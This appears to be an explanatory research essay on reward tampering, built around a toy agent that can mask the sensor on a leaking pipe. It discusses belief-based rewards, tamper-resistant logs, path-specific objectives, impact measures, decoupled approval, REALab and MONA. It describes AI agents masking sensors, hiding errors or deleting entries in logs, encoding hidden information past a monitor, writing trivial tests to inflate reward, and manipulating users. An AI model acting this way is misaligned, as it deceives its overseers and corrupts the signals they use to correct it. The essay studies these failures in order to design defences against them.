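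The agent's reason to keep observing depends on the world being uncertain. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model needs no further observations and so puts no extra value on them. The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The designer can describe something, such as a particular person's health, but the agent then has to find a match in its model, and there may not be one. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but adds that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

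Everitt and Hutter's version gives the reward program the agent's belief state, a summary of past actions and observations that the agent uses to predict what comes next. For the leak, the belief is the probability that the pipe is dry, given the agent's action and the reading. The table includes the action of both repairing the pipe and masking the sensor, with a total penalty of 0.35. The last two columns are for reward programs that give a reward of 1 if the probability reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

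| Action | Reward is the reading | Reward is the probability | Pays 1 at 0.95 or more | Pays 1 at 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mask | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair and mask | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0.65 |

An agent that masks the sensor knows that it has done so and learns nothing from the reading, so masking alone no longer benefits it under any of the three belief-based rewards. But the lowest threshold still gives the agent a reason to repair the pipe and then cover the sensor. After a repair the agent is 90% sure that the pipe is dry, which is enough to collect the reward, and a reading from an intact sensor could only cause it to lose that reward. Everitt and Hutter's advice to give reward only when the task has clearly been completed avoids this.

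The path test doesn't show the improvement. It still flags the sensor because a path runs from the decision through the sensor's condition, the reading and now the belief to the utility. The formal incentive also remains, as it did when masking was too expensive. Under the probability reward, the agent's utility would rise from 0.6 to 0.7 if a mask appeared without its knowledge after a repair, but none of its four actions produces a mask that it doesn't know about.

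An agent that could change its predictive model, the part that turns its history into beliefs, might get the same result by adopting a model in which masked sensors are accurate. The design therefore has to remove any reason to change the model. Everitt and Hutter do this by scoring imagined futures with the present predictive model, as they did with the present reward function. As before, an agent that plans for later changes may have an incentive to preserve its current model. An agent that ignores later changes has no incentive to influence the model, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

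### Reading the agent's beliefs

Belief-based rewards solve the problem only if the reward program can work out from the belief state whether the task is done, which is the most demanding assumption. One model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program written for the first would reward the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second, even though nothing in the world had changed. Ordinary further training could cause this switch. If the program misreads some belief states, the agent may also gain by entering them, which brings back reward gaming at a different point.

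Everitt and Hutter reply that an agent with no reason to tamper with its model keeps a stable relationship between the world and its beliefs, so people can in principle learn to decode them. A designer can label each entry in a grid, but a neural network's belief state is a long list of unlabelled numbers. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note that querying a model's beliefs requires translating its concepts into human ones, and they describe the problem of finding out what a model knows as unsolved. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) sketches a way to approach the translation from the human side, using large pretrained models to represent an evaluator's concepts and beliefs. The proposal relies on evidence that simple linear maps can connect a model's concepts to human ones.

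The beliefs must also contain the relevant fact. If a model learns by predicting its observations, keeping track of the real diamonds in the grid can help it predict them, because the pictures can come off the lens and reveal the diamonds. If the pictures were permanent, no later observation would depend on what lay behind them, so the belief state could leave it out.

### Logs

Logs raise the same problem with a delay, because the evaluator reads them after the agent has acted. The path test applies to logs unchanged, although nobody appears to have published a causal influence diagram with a node for a log or an audit. The nearest equivalents are the overseer's approval in *MONA*'s diagram and the user's feedback in Everitt and Hutter's.

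Suppose the leak agent gets the original reward for the sensor's reading, and a log records each day whether the sensor was masked. If nobody acts on the log, no arrow leaves it in the diagram, so it passes the test and the agent has no reason to falsify it. But the log doesn't discourage masking either, because deleting it from the diagram wouldn't change the utility of any policy. The agent still masks the sensor to get 0.9.

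Now suppose an auditor reads the log and deducts 0.5 if the agent masks the sensor. Masking is then worth 0.4, so the agent repairs the pipe. The diagram has a path from the decision through the sensor's condition, the log and the audit to the utility, so the test flags the log. It would flag any log that deters the agent this way, because a log can deter misconduct only if misconduct changes the log and the log changes the agent's utility.

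The agent may also be able to avoid the deduction by deleting the log entry. If it can mask the sensor and delete the entry for a further penalty of 0.05, its expected reward is 0.85. Deleting gives a higher expected reward than repairing whenever the further penalty is below 0.3. We can find this route in the diagram by removing the sensor's condition and searching forwards from the decision again, as we did with the flow meter. If the search still reaches the log, the agent can change the entry by some means other than the event that the entry records.

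Engineers can partly protect logs from tampering by an agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes append-only storage and hash-chained records, in which each record carries a code computed from the one before, so later changes can be detected. It also reports that a centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves. These measures protect existing entries, but they don't ensure that the entries are true or that the agent hasn't kept others out of the log.

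Agents write part of their own logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording an agent's tool calls, their outcomes, and its reasoning, including the plans it rejected. A separate server can record the tool calls, but the agent supplies the account of its reasoning, so the diagram has an arrow directly from the agent's decision to that log entry.

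Lang and colleagues analyse an agent that installs software and can add a command that discards error messages, which keeps them out of the log. A person who sees only the log compares the agent's attempts, and these comparisons are used to train it. If the log doesn't mention an installation, the person may suspect that the agent hid a failure or may assume that it never tried. If the person is not suspicious enough, training teaches the agent to hide errors. In simulations, the agent switched between hiding errors and logging them exactly where the theory predicted.

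An auditor can penalize a missing entry as heavily as an entry that shows a mask. Deleting the entry in the leak example would then be worth only 0.35. But too much suspicion can also distort the agent's behavior. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation produces no log output by default. If the person distrusts missing output too much, the agent learns to produce long logs that the person would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that when training of this kind goes wrong because the evaluator sees only part of what happened, the resulting policy must inflate its apparent performance or give up some real performance to look better. The result holds when the observations are a fixed function of the state.

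A path through a log can also give the agent a reason to keep the log working. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs a package on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the package is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does better not to run it. With a log, the person runs it only after a success, for an average of 0.5. An assistant that shares the person's reward therefore turns logging back on. Emmons and colleagues prove that such an assistant never needs to interfere with the person's observations if it has no information that the person lacks.

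An audit can create a path to the agent's reward without deducting anything. If the auditor revokes the agent's access after a bad entry, the agent loses the rewards it would have earned later. *MONA* avoids such paths by having the overseer approve each action without looking at its consequences. In one of its experiments, a language model agent had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, which predicted the right decision in the artificial data. When approval instead depended on the decision a fixed model made from the summary, the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

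People can also act on a log in ways that don't affect the agent's reward. An auditor who reads that the sensor was masked could send a plumber once the agent's reward is final. The log would then have no path to the utility, and the agent would have no reason to falsify it. The plumber would fix the pipe, but the agent would still mask the sensor the next day.

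## Ignoring the sensor in the objective, and the damage this still allows

If an agent can affect the sensor that determines its reward, and the designer has no other measurement to use, the designer can still change how the agent scores its options. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a path-specific objective, which scores each action as though it had no effect on the sensor and counts only its effects on utility through other routes.

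They designed it for variables they call delicate, which are both subtle and manipulable. A variable is subtle if it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical even to rank the possible values. A sensor's condition is subtle for another reason, because everyone agrees that the sensor should work, but a penalty for covering it may be unenforceable if the reward program gets its information only from that sensor.

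### Scoring an action with the sensor held at a default

Let X be the delicate variable, d the action we want to score, and d̄ a default action that the designer picks in advance. The agent maximises

$$\text{score}(d) = \mathbb{E}\big[U_{d,\,X_{\bar d}}\big]$$

which is the utility it would expect if it did d but X took the value it would have had under d̄. This is the nested counterfactual from the definition of an instrumental control incentive. There it served to diagnose an agent's objective, and here it becomes the objective.

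The formal definition uses Pearl's path-specific effects, in which a change to a cause travels along only some of the arrows. The path-specific objective is the effect on utility of switching from d̄ to d when the change cannot travel along the arrows into X. This effect equals the score above minus the utility of the default action, which is the same for every d, so both versions rank the actions identically.

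In the leak example, the delicate variable is the sensor's condition C, and the default is to do nothing, which leaves the sensor intact. So we hold C at 1, work out the pipe's state from the action, and subtract the action's cost from what the intact sensor would read.

| Action | Cost | Ordinary expected utility | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mask | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
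| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair and mask | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The agent now repairs the pipe and leaves the sensor alone. The scores match those from rewarding the agent's belief that the pipe is dry. The designer doesn't have to decode the agent's beliefs, but does need a model of what an intact sensor would have read.

There is no incentive on C because C no longer descends from the decision in the calculation the agent optimises, and the first half of the soundness proof applies. Masking still covers the sensor in the real world. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the edited diagram is the right one for identifying the agent's incentives because the agent's policy is optimal for that diagram.

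The result depends on which variable the designer holds fixed. Suppose we held the reading O at its default instead of holding C at its default. Doing nothing leaves the pipe leaking, so O would be 0 for every action, and the scores would be −0.3 for repairing, −0.1 for masking and 0 for doing nothing. The agent would do nothing, because repairing, like masking, could raise the score only through the reading.

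The default also matters. If the designer copied it from an old policy that masked the sensor, C would be 0 for every action and the reading would always be "safe". Doing nothing would then get the highest score, 1. The agent would leave the pipe leaking and the sensor uncovered, because its plan assumes a mask that isn't there.

For an agent that acts repeatedly, the calculation assumes that its later actions follow the policy it currently expects to follow. The designer must also specify how the delicate variable would develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to do this, from most principled to crudest: simulate its development under a trusted policy, write a rule for how it usually changes, or keep it at its present value. The default must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is choosing, because that would restore the path. Experiments alone cannot identify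 these effects over more than one step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

Some of the redesigns for reward tampering are special cases of this approach, with the reward function as the delicate variable. Keeping it at its present value gives current-reward-function optimisation, and setting it to the value it would have had under a safe policy gives the counterfactual design.

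*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes the same manoeuvre as a planning method. The agent models a world that deliberately differs from the real one, finds the action that would do best there, and performs that action in the real world. In the leak example, the agent would plan in a world where none of its actions can cover the sensor. Holtman uses the method to design an emergency stop button and an input terminal through which people can improve the agent's reward function, while suppressing the agent's incentive to manipulate them.

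### An agent that will not push someone aside

In the first experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but opens the short path. The person's position is the delicate variable.

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent plans as though the person stays put, in which case the short path gives no reward, so it takes the long one for a reward of 1. The experimenters also scored both agents with a reward, not used in training, that deducts 11 for barging. The ordinary agent gets −1 on that score and the path-specific agent gets 1.

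They then gave the path-specific agent a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step, so it sometimes barged by accident. Once the person is in the river, the agent's present-value default becomes "in the river", and it takes the short path. Its average reward rises to 1.43, and its score with the deduction is 0.9. The agent adapts to a change in the delicate variable, although it would never have made that change to profit from it.

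### Drift without a motive

An agent that doesn't use a variable as a means may still change it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that the delicate variable must be stable: actions that aren't aimed at it must be unlikely to harm it. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They also borrow the distinction in computer security between protection against accidents and protection against attackers. Having to type "Delete my_repo" before a program deletes your files makes accidental deletion unlikely, but an attacker can type the phrase too. The path-specific objective suits variables that are protected against accidents, even if an attacker could still change them.

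Their second experiment shows what happens when the condition fails. They simulated a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article over 2,000 steps. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and every user grew more interested in the topics they were shown. Several versions of the system learned from clicks, and every ten steps the training procedure replaced the worst versions with copies of the best. This selection favors versions that make their users more predictable.

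The experimenters treated users' preferences as delicate and compared the three kinds of default over 100 runs. All three slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, with similar accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one causes more because it keeps showing people the topics they already like. Removing the incentive removed only the part of the drift that came from selection.

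Farquhar and colleagues don't offer a way to prove that a variable is stable. One bad outcome from natural behaviour disproves stability, but a claim of stability is always empirical and a matter of degree. They add that earlier proposals of the same kind, including the redesigns for reward tampering, also rely on stability without acknowledging it.

### A quicker repair that cuts the cable

The leak example fails the condition once we add one action. Suppose the agent can do a quicker repair that works as often as the careful one and costs 0.2 instead of 0.3, but requires sawing through the sensor's cable. A disconnected sensor always reads "safe", so C becomes 0.

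The path-specific objective holds C at 1 and scores the quicker repair at 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the careful repair at 0.6, so the agent chooses the quicker repair, which cuts the cable. That repair fails one time in ten, and the supervisor then reads "safe" while the pipe leaks. With the careful repair, the supervisor would have seen any leak and could have sent a plumber.

The agent has no incentive to control the sensor here, since it would score the same if the cable repaired itself. But it also gives the cable no weight, so it would cut the cable for any saving, even a hundredth of the one above. The flow meter design has the same weakness. If the flow meter in the locked cabinet always works, the quicker repair is worth 0.7 there too, and the agent disconnects the supervisor's sensor even though the reward program never reads it.

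Such damage can be systematic rather than random and rare. Farquhar and colleagues, building on an observation by Armstrong and Gorman, note that a variable may be statistically linked to the utility without lying on any path to it. In their example, the content a user finds most interesting is also the content that would radicalise them, so a recommender that pursues only interest radicalises the user as reliably as one that aims to. In the leak example, the cheapest route to the pipe runs through the cable, so a system that minimises cost will go through the cable every time.

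### Impact incentives

Carey defines a concept that covers side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable X, relative to a baseline policy π′, if every optimal policy π moves X away from the value it would have under the baseline. Let δ measure the distance between two values, and let c be a threshold above zero. The condition is that every optimal policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(X_{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, X_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\big] > c$$

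When the quicker repair is available, the path-specific agent's only optimal policy is to use it, which makes C equal to 0. Under the baseline of doing nothing, C is 1. The distance between these values is 1 on every draw, so there is an impact incentive on the sensor for any threshold below 1. Without the quicker repair, the agent repairs carefully, C stays at 1 and there is no impact incentive.

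A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if the decision has a directed path to X and a directed path to some utility node. The two paths may be entirely separate.

1. If no path runs from the decision to X, then X has the same value on every draw whatever the policy, and the distance from the baseline is zero.
2. If no path runs from the decision to any utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline itself, which is at distance zero from itself.
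3. If both paths exist, take the copying model from the completeness proof for control incentives and extend it to both paths. The only optimal choice is 1, so X is 1. A baseline that always chooses 0 leaves X at 0.

For the design with the flow meter, the two tests give different answers about the original sensor.

| Variable | Admits a control incentive | Admits an impact incentive |
|---|---|---|
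| S, state of the pipe | yes | yes |
| C, condition of the original sensor | no | yes |
| O, reading of the original sensor | no | yes |
| K, condition of the flow meter | no | no |
| R, reading of the flow meter | yes | yes |

Any useful agent can affect its own utility, so the second path always exists. The test therefore clears a sensor only if there is no path to it from the decision. Removing every path from the sensor to the utility is the safer way to pass the test for control incentives, but it gives no protection against side effects. An engineer who wants to use the graph to rule out both kinds of interference has to keep the agent physically away from the sensor, which path-specific objectives were meant to make unnecessary.

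Impact incentives also depend less than control incentives do on how the analyst draws the agent. Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example about a Q-learner, a program that estimates the reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram's utility is the reward, the next state of the world lies on the path to it and may carry a control incentive. If we draw only the part of the program that picks the highest estimate, its utility is the estimate, which depends on the present state and the action, so the next state is a side effect with no control incentive. The program affects the world in the same way in both drawings, and an impact incentive on the next state is possible in both.

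### Penalising changes to the sensor

The natural response to the cut cable is to penalise the agent for changing the sensor. An impact measure is a penalty term in the objective that grows as a variable moves away from its baseline. Suppose the agent loses λ whenever C differs from the value it would have if the agent did nothing. We can add this penalty to the ordinary reward for the reading or to the path-specific score.

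| Action | Reward for the reading, with penalty | Path-specific score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful repair | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Quicker repair | 0.8 − λ | 0.7 − λ |
| Mask | 0.9 − λ | −0.1 − λ |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary reward, the agent chooses the careful repair only if the penalty exceeds 0.3, because the penalty has to outweigh everything the agent gains from a false reading. With the path-specific objective, the penalty only has to exceed 0.1, which is what the agent saves by using the quicker method. The two remedies therefore work well together, because the path-specific objective removes the gain from deception and the penalty offsets the remaining incentive to use the quicker method.

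The penalty depends on C, so the diagram gains an arrow from C to a new utility node for the penalty. This also puts the sensor back on a path from the decision to the utility. If λ is 0.5 and the agent repairs carefully, it gets 0.6. If C alone took the value that masking would give it, the agent would get 0.1. The agent again has a control incentive on the sensor, but now it gains by keeping the sensor in its baseline state. A design with a good impact measure will always fail the path test on the variable that the measure protects.

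That incentive can do harm in two ways. The first depends on the baseline. If the designer fixes the baseline at "connected", the agent gains by keeping out a technician who has come to replace the sensor. If the baseline is whatever would have happened if the agent had done nothing, the agent has no reason to obstruct the technician, who would have come anyway. But if a vandal would have cut the cable, that baseline is a disconnected sensor, and the agent would be penalized for stopping the vandal.

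The second concerns how the program that applies the penalty learns about the sensor's condition. Suppose the sensor sends a regular signal down the cable, and the program deducts λ when the signal stops. The agent can then use the quicker repair and imitate the signal. If the imitation lowers the score by a further 0.05, the agent scores 0.65, which is still higher than the careful repair. This holds whenever the imitation lowers the score by less than 0.1. The signal is a new measurement that the designer has to protect, because the agent can gain by controlling it, as it could with the old one.

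Carey suggests choosing between path-specific objectives and impact measures according to the designer's concern. If the designer worries that the agent will use a variable as a means to its goal, a path-specific objective removes that incentive and still lets the variable change for other reasons. This suits people's preferences, since users should remain free to discover new interests. If the designer knows how the variable should behave and wants to prevent any departure, whoever causes it, an impact measure fits better. Carey's example is a recommender that should actively resist content creators who push users towards extremism.

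It is usually easy to say what condition a sensor should be in, unlike what opinions a person should have. This favours the impact measure, provided the designer can check the sensor's condition in a way the agent can't influence. Otherwise, the agent can avoid the penalty by making a damaged sensor look intact. The path-specific objective is then the better choice as long as the agent's ordinary work keeps it away from the sensor, which isn't true of an agent that saws through walls to reach pipes.

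Measuring impact in each case again requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under the other policy. Carey notes that a designer can avoid this by comparing only how often the variable takes each value under the two policies, which experiments can measure, but this is a weaker test. Suppose the sensor would fail one day in ten without the agent's interference, and repairs fail equally often. An agent that kept the sensor running on the days it would have failed, and disconnected it whenever a repair failed, would leave the sensor's overall failure rate unchanged, and the supervisor would never see a leak.

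### Asking about one action while taking another

Training methods can also cut the path between an action and its measurement. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from an agent that learns from a supervisor's approval, a rating that already takes an action's long-term consequences into account. Normally the agent receives a rating of the action it takes, so if that action tampers with the rating, the tampering gets the credit.

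Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It performs one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the action it asked about. Suppose the leak agent is equally likely to repair and to mask. An honest supervisor rates repairing 0.6 and masking −0.1, but masking corrupts the rating channel, which raises the next rating by 1.

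| | Average rating of repairing | Average rating of masking |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Rating the action taken | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Rating a separately drawn action | 1.1 | 0.4 |

When the agent receives ratings of the action it takes, training favours masking. If it instead draws the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, it masks half the time whichever action it asks about. Both ratings therefore rise by 0.5, the gap between them stays at the correct value of 0.7, and training favours repairing.

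Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds in general for their version of policy-gradient training, as long as the corruption adds the same amount to the rating of whatever action the agent asks about. They admit that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action raises only its own rating. For instance, if the agent masks the sensor and persuades the supervisor that masking is good practice, the supervisor will rate masking higher but not repairing. The supervisor's job is also harder, because it involves judging actions that nobody took.

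### Feedback the agent can pick up and carry

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that the same group built to test the method. The agent moves around a three-dimensional room collecting apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes its feedback, and the agent can push the blocks or pick them up like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later one.

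Small apples are worth 1. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. The experimenters counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the number the feedback program wrote.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
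| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward delivered directly, without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions gathered apples as intended, but picked up a block when their route took them next to one. Decoupling removed most of this tampering. Compared with the ideal agent in the last row, decoupled approval lost about 7% of the return with policy gradients and about 20% with Q-learning. The approval came from a network that was trained on the true reward and did not take tampering into account, so these figures assume an accurate supervisor.

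The agent in the last row disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, even though it had nothing to gain from them. This is the same problem as the cut cable, observed in an experiment. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell an agent that tampers from one that fails to look after the blocks, so they recommend comparing each design with a baseline.

The experimenters also tried a penalty that works like an impact measure. They trained a network to detect tampering, deducted reward according to its output, and ended the episode when it gave tampering a probability above 50%. For the agent that received its reward directly, this cut disturbances from 6% to 2%, and the return fell only from 14.8 to 14.4. For the agent that received its reward through the blocks, the tampering rate was 84%, no better than without the penalty. That agent learned to spin between the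 two blocks and shift each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. So the penalty reduced accidents in an agent that had no reason to touch the blocks but failed against one that did, as expected from the arithmetic for the leak.

### The cost of a short horizon

*MONA* cuts a different path, the one from an action to the agent's own later rewards. In its clearest example, the agent writes its own measurement. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten test cases, which another model scored for validity and correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. Gemini then wrote code and earned reward for passing those tests. Over ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them. Its measured reward was high,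 but its code did badly on separate tests it had not written. MONA used the same rewards but passed no credit from the second step back to the first. This led to lower measured reward but code that did better on the separate tests.

In the loan experiment, the designers wanted the model to ignore nationality, even though using it would raise the model's score. In the artificial data, an applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality always did. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than any model could without using nationality, yet the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on an application, the MONA model's results barely changed, while the ordinarily trained model's fell sharply.

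MONA can also lose legitimate reward, because its training makes only a single step of improvement on the judgement behind the approval. If the approval reflects how well some expert would do from the next state onwards, the resulting policy does at least as well as that expert, and with perfect approval it is optimal. But MONA can't learn a strategy whose merit the overseer doesn't see in advance. The paper's example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. In January 2025 the paper recommended relying on monitoring for the systems of the time and keeping MONA for more capable ones.

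A designer can recover some of this by letting the agent optimise over a few steps instead of one. In the grid with the camera, when the approval was noisy, an agent with too short a horizon failed to do the task, one with a medium horizon pushed in a single block as intended, and one with a longer horizon again blocked the camera.

Improving the overseer's approval can also recover performance, but it can reintroduce the problem. An overseer might consult a prediction market about whether the agent's plan will succeed. In the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and forecast a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high.

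MONA's appendix also points out that a short-sighted agent can still complete a multi-step reward hack by accident, if the first step happens to be worth taking on its own. Suppose the leak agent works two shifts under MONA, and its overseer, who doesn't know that the quicker repair disconnects the sensor's cable, approves of both repairs equally. In the morning the agent picks the quicker repair because it is cheaper. In the evening the disconnected sensor reads "safe" whatever the state of the pipe, so the agent gets the most reward by leaving the pipe alone.

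## The case that graphs can screen designs but not certify them

Some of the people who developed the path test make modest claims for it, and Carey lists its limits at length. The test can rule out an incentive or show that one is possible, but it can't show that one exists or how strong it is. Engineers may also know too little to draw the graph, or enough that they don't need it. They can still use the test to reject or repair a design early on, but they need other evidence before calling the finished system safe.

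### How often a possible incentive is a real one

It is still unknown how often an incentive that a graph admits is real. To find out, Carey suggests adapting Meek's 1995 argument about d-separation. Meek showed that if a graph does not d-separate two variables, they are dependent for almost every choice of probabilities. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as two effects that cancel.

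The leak example suggests that such a result would not help a certifier much. With masking at 0.1, the agent has no incentive on the pipe's state S, because a masked sensor's reading does not depend on the pipe. If the mask slips off once in a thousand times, an agent that masks the sensor expects 0.899. It would expect 0.8999 if the pipe alone took the state that a repair would give it, so there is now an incentive on S worth 0.0009. Almost any imperfection in the mask creates such an incentive, so the incentives that a graph admits may nearly all exist in the strict sense. But the definition treats a difference of 0.0009 the same as a difference of 1.

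### Why realistic diagrams flag almost every sensor

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains that a causal diagram's assumptions lie in its missing arrows. An engineer who is unsure whether one thing affects another therefore has to draw the arrow, which can add paths to the diagram but never remove any.

Suppose an agent looks after a server and earns reward while a website stays up. The server keeps a log that nobody reads, but the log takes up disk space, and a full disk would bring the website down. The graph therefore has a path from the agent's actions through the log and the free disk space to the reward, so the test flags the log. On a machine with plenty of free space, though, the agent would gain almost nothing by trimming the log.

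A rough calculation shows how quickly such paths accumulate. Put the variables in causal order between the decision and the utility, and suppose that each node has a one in five chance of directly affecting each later node, independently of the others. If the decision has reached r nodes so far, counting itself, the next node escapes its influence with probability 0.8^r. The expected number of nodes that escape, however large the diagram, is at most

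$$\sum_{r=1}^{\infty} \frac{0.8^r}{1-0.8^r} \approx 9.6$$

Running the same sum backwards from the utility limits the number of variables with no path to it. The test therefore clears at most about 19 variables on average, so it flags at least 81 variables in a diagram of 100 and at least 98% in a diagram of 1,000.

Real diagrams are not random, and a designer can remove arrows on purpose, as with the locked cabinet for the flow meter. Without such isolation, the test will usually flag most of the sensors in a large diagram. In *MONA*'s diagram of ordinary reinforcement learning, for example, it flags any sensor that forms part of a later state.

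### One graph at four prices

The table shows what happens to the sensor's condition C in the original leak example as the penalty for masking rises. The fourth column shows how much the agent's utility would change if C alone took the value it would have under the other choice (masking or repairing).

| Penalty for masking | Graph admits an incentive on C | What the agent does | Change in utility if C alone switches | Gain from masking instead of repairing |
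|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | yes | masks | −1 | 0.3 |
| 0.39 | yes | masks | −1 | 0.01 |
| 0.41 | yes | repairs | +0.1 | −0.01 |
| 5 | yes | repairs | +0.1 | −4.6 |

The graph is the same in every row, and the incentive is always present, even at a penalty of 5, where masking would make no sense. The size of the incentive, in the fourth column, jumps once and is otherwise constant, so it doesn't show how close the agent is to switching its choice. An auditor would want the last column, which shows how much the agent would gain by tampering and how small a change in rewards or penalties would reverse its choice.

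The direction of a response can matter as much as its size. In a chapter on shutdown, Carey describes a chatbot whose user is equally likely to want the conversation to continue or to stop. The chatbot can manipulate the user into asking for the opposite of what they want. It will stop exactly when the user wants it to if it leaves the user alone and obeys, or if it manipulates the user and then does the reverse of what they ask. Both policies have the same graph, both give the user an expected utility of one half, and in both the chatbot's decision depends entirely on the request, but only the first leaves the user in control. Carey concludes that researchers should start from a safety problem such as control and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts and then looking for uses.

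### Too little knowledge and too much

An engineer who knows nothing about how the parts of a system affect one another has to draw every arrow, and the test then flags everything between the decision and the utility. The redesigns require even more knowledge. Carey explains that to give a recommender a path-specific objective, a designer needs either the system's own causal model of how it changes users' preferences or data on how those preferences develop naturally. Most leading AI systems didn't use causal models when Carey wrote in 2024, and user data can be expensive.

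The designer might get the graph from the agent. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that keeps achieving its goals under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Carey doubts that this helps much yet. Real agents don't cope with every possible change, and what they have learned may be spread over millions of weights that people can't easily read. The proof also covers only the effects of interventions, and there is less reason to expect an agent to have learned nested counterfactuals, which describe situations that never occur.

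With plenty of experimental data, engineers don't need the graph. A thousand runs of the leak system with each action would show that the system gains from masking, while the graph shows only that it might. Most engineers have some experimental data and some prior knowledge of the arrows, so Carey suggests looking for methods that combine the two.

### Why no experiment reveals the size of an incentive

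The fourth column of the table is a nested counterfactual. Medical statisticians call this kind of quantity a natural indirect effect, the part of a treatment's effect that runs through an intermediate variable, the mediator. To estimate it from data, they usually assume "cross-world independence", which means that the value the mediator would have had under one treatment is independent of the outcome the patient would have had under the other. No patient receives both treatments at once, so these two values can't be observed together. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, conclude that nobody can verify the assumption, even in principle, without relying on others that are equally problematic.

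They illustrate this with knee surgery, which may improve quality of life by helping people walk faster. They imagine a gene that slows walking (the mediator) only in people who don't have the surgery and lowers quality of life (the outcome) through worse scarring only in people who do. The estimate would be biased, and ordinary data would not reveal it.

In the leak example, frost could play the part of the gene. Suppose the unreliable mask works with probability 0.8 and the penalty for masking is 0.5, so the agent repairs the pipe and expects a utility of 0.6. Suppose also that repairs fail only on frosty days, one day in ten, and that masks always slip off in frost. On a mild day the repair works, so the sensor reads "safe" whether or not anything covers it. On a frosty day the mask would have slipped off. Setting C to the state it would have under masking therefore never changes the agent's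 utility, so there is no incentive on C. If masks instead slipped only on mild days, the same change to C would raise the agent's utility from 0.6 to 0.7. Each action has the same success rate in both cases, so no one can distinguish the cases by trying the actions on different days without also recording the frost.

Experiments can still give bounds. Let $p_c$ be how often masking leaves the sensor in condition c, and let $r_c$ be how often a repair produces a "safe" reading when a technician puts the sensor in condition c. The probability P of a "safe" reading when the agent repairs and C alone takes its masked value then satisfies

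$$\sum_c \max(0,\ p_c + r_c - 1)\ \le\ P\ \le\ \sum_c \min(p_c,\ r_c)$$

Here $p_0$ is 0.8 and $r_0$ is 1, while $p_1$ is 0.2 and $r_1$ is 0.9. P therefore lies between 0.9 and 1, and the two frost examples give the ends of that range.

Settling the matter would take what Andrews and Didelez call a crossover trial without carryover effects, in which the same individual goes through one condition, returns exactly to the starting state, and then goes through the other. This is rarely possible with patients, but it is easier with software in a simulator, because an engineer can save the state and the random seed, run the agent's action, restore everything, and run the other action. The result holds for the simulator, but the deployed system may face frost that the simulator leaves out.

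### Measures that experiments can supply

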